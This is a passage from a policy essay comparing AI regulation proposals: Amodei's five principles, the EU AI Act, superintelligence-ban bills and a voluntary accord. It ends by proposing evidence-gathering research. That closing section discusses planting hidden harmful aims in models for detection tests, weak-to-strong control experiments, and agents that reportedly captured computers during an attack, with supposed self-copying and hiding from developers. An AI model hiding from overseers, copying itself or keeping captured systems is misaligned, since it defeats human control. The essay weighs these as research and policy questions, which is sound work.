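In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed five much stricter principles for regulation. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026, in Japanese), the principles would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies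 or licensed third parties would test the models. The authorities could stop the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society, or that had reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety standard for that level.

These two powers put the burden of proof on different parties. After an inconclusive test, the company may be able to carry on because officials can't show that its model poses an unacceptable risk, or officials may be able to stop the company because it can't show that it meets the safety standard. The outcome would depend on how Congress wrote the standards, and nobody has written them yet.

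Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the wait to a reactor's "control rod". A wait that long would allow at most about four to six such steps a year, and fewer once training time is included. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The authorities could extend a wait, but as Mynavi News describes the rule, the company wouldn't have to prove anything for the wait to end on time.

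Amodei thinks that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Even if Amodei were wrong, the five principles would be useful as long as the tests could reveal his mistake. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that the tests could. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

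Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will support a bill containing them. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has actively promoted is the October draft. Congress could test his prediction by introducing a bill based on the essay.

### Laws, bills and a voluntary accord

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a presumption much as a court does. If a company trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and puts it in a stricter class. The company may offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception, and the European Commission decides whether to accept them. Companies with models in the stricter class must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.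 The Commission can fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so they would offer less protection against a system that escaped during training.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules existed. A company could not end the ban or the pause by producing evidence.

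The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill on 8 September. It would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to promote an international ban, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. More than 70 members of Parliament from several parties have asked the prime minister to adopt the bill. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the campaigning group behind it, describes no test that a developer could pass to lift the ban. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes its ban conditional on scientific consensus, but neither Miotti's account of this bill nor the reported terms of the American one includes that condition. Deciding whether a given system was a superintelligence would still require evidence.

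The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and the Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026, in Greek) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments would endanger the public.

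Companies produce much of the evidence under most of these schemes. The schemes differ more in who judges it and what happens when the judge can't decide.

| Scheme | Legal force | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | European Commission | Model usually stays on the market |
| Anthropic's October draft | None | US government, using registered evaluators | Release goes ahead |
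| Amodei's five principles | None | Public authority, using licensed testers | Depends on how Congress writes the standards |
| OpenAI's 30 November proposal | None | Nobody named | Company should not cross the threshold |
| Sanders–Casar and Sobel bills | None unless passed | Somebody must decide what counts as superintelligence | No safety evidence would lift the ban |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Board committees and outside auditors | No legal consequence |

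Most evidence about AI is now inconclusive, so the last column may matter most. An outside judge also needs access to the evidence. Asma Shora, writing in the Hindustan Times, says that OpenAI's outside investigators struggled to obtain the full data and could not query the model involved. She puts the onus on companies and wants auditors to have access that a company can't withdraw. Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would have much the same access as employees, could meet part of this need if the law protected their positions.

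### What should change people's minds

The most useful new evidence would come from tests that strategic systems fail more often than safe ones. Researchers could secretly train harmful aims into some models and ask a separate team to identify them. Suppose the team caught 95 per cent of the harmful models and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the safe ones. If it then cleared a new model that had a 50 per cent chance of being harmful, the risk would fall to 5 per cent. If it had caught only half of the harmful models, the risk would fall to about 34 per cent. Aims that researchers plant may be easier to find than ones that develop during training, so even an excellent result should reduce the estimated risk somewhat less than this calculation implies.

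Yudkowsky and Soares should become less worried if teams kept passing such tests as the models improved, especially if the models could have noticed the tests and tried to fool the teams. Barak and other optimists should become more worried if the teams did well with weaker models but began to miss harmful aims in stronger ones. Barak expects lessons from weaker systems to carry over, and such failures would be fairly direct evidence that an important lesson had not.

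Accurate predictions would also help. OpenAI could publish the abilities and faults it expects from models between 0.7 and 0.68 before it trains them. If it got several generations right, including faults that nobody had seen before, outsiders would have some reason to trust its predictions for the next one. Repeated bad surprises would suggest that its safety arguments have a high chance of being flawed, and the formula from *Probing the Improbable* shows how much that would matter.

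Researchers can study human control directly by having weaker supervisors, human or AI, manage a stronger system in a sealed setting, and then widening the gap in ability. If the supervisors succeed 95 per cent of the time with both a small gap and a much larger one, Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible becomes harder to believe. If their success falls to 80 per cent and then to 50 as the gap widens, LeCun and Andreessen have less reason to be confident. These experiments would not test a superintelligence, but they would show whether control weakens as the gap grows.

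In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents seemed to be trying to get a better score. It would be much more alarming if an agent that already had its score went on copying itself, hiding from its developer or holding on to the computers it had captured. That would show the trait that sceptics say nobody has seen. A sceptic who would still call it an ordinary software fault should say now what she would count as evidence of danger. Pessimists should be somewhat reassured if agents repeatedly had real chances to keep control of captured computers, saw no sign that anyone was watching, and gave up control.

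Both sides should write down what they expect before they see the results. An inspector who chose the test load after watching a bridge bend could pass or fail any bridge she liked. For AI, both sides would also have to agree on the tests and who runs them, and the company that owns the model would have to give the tester access.
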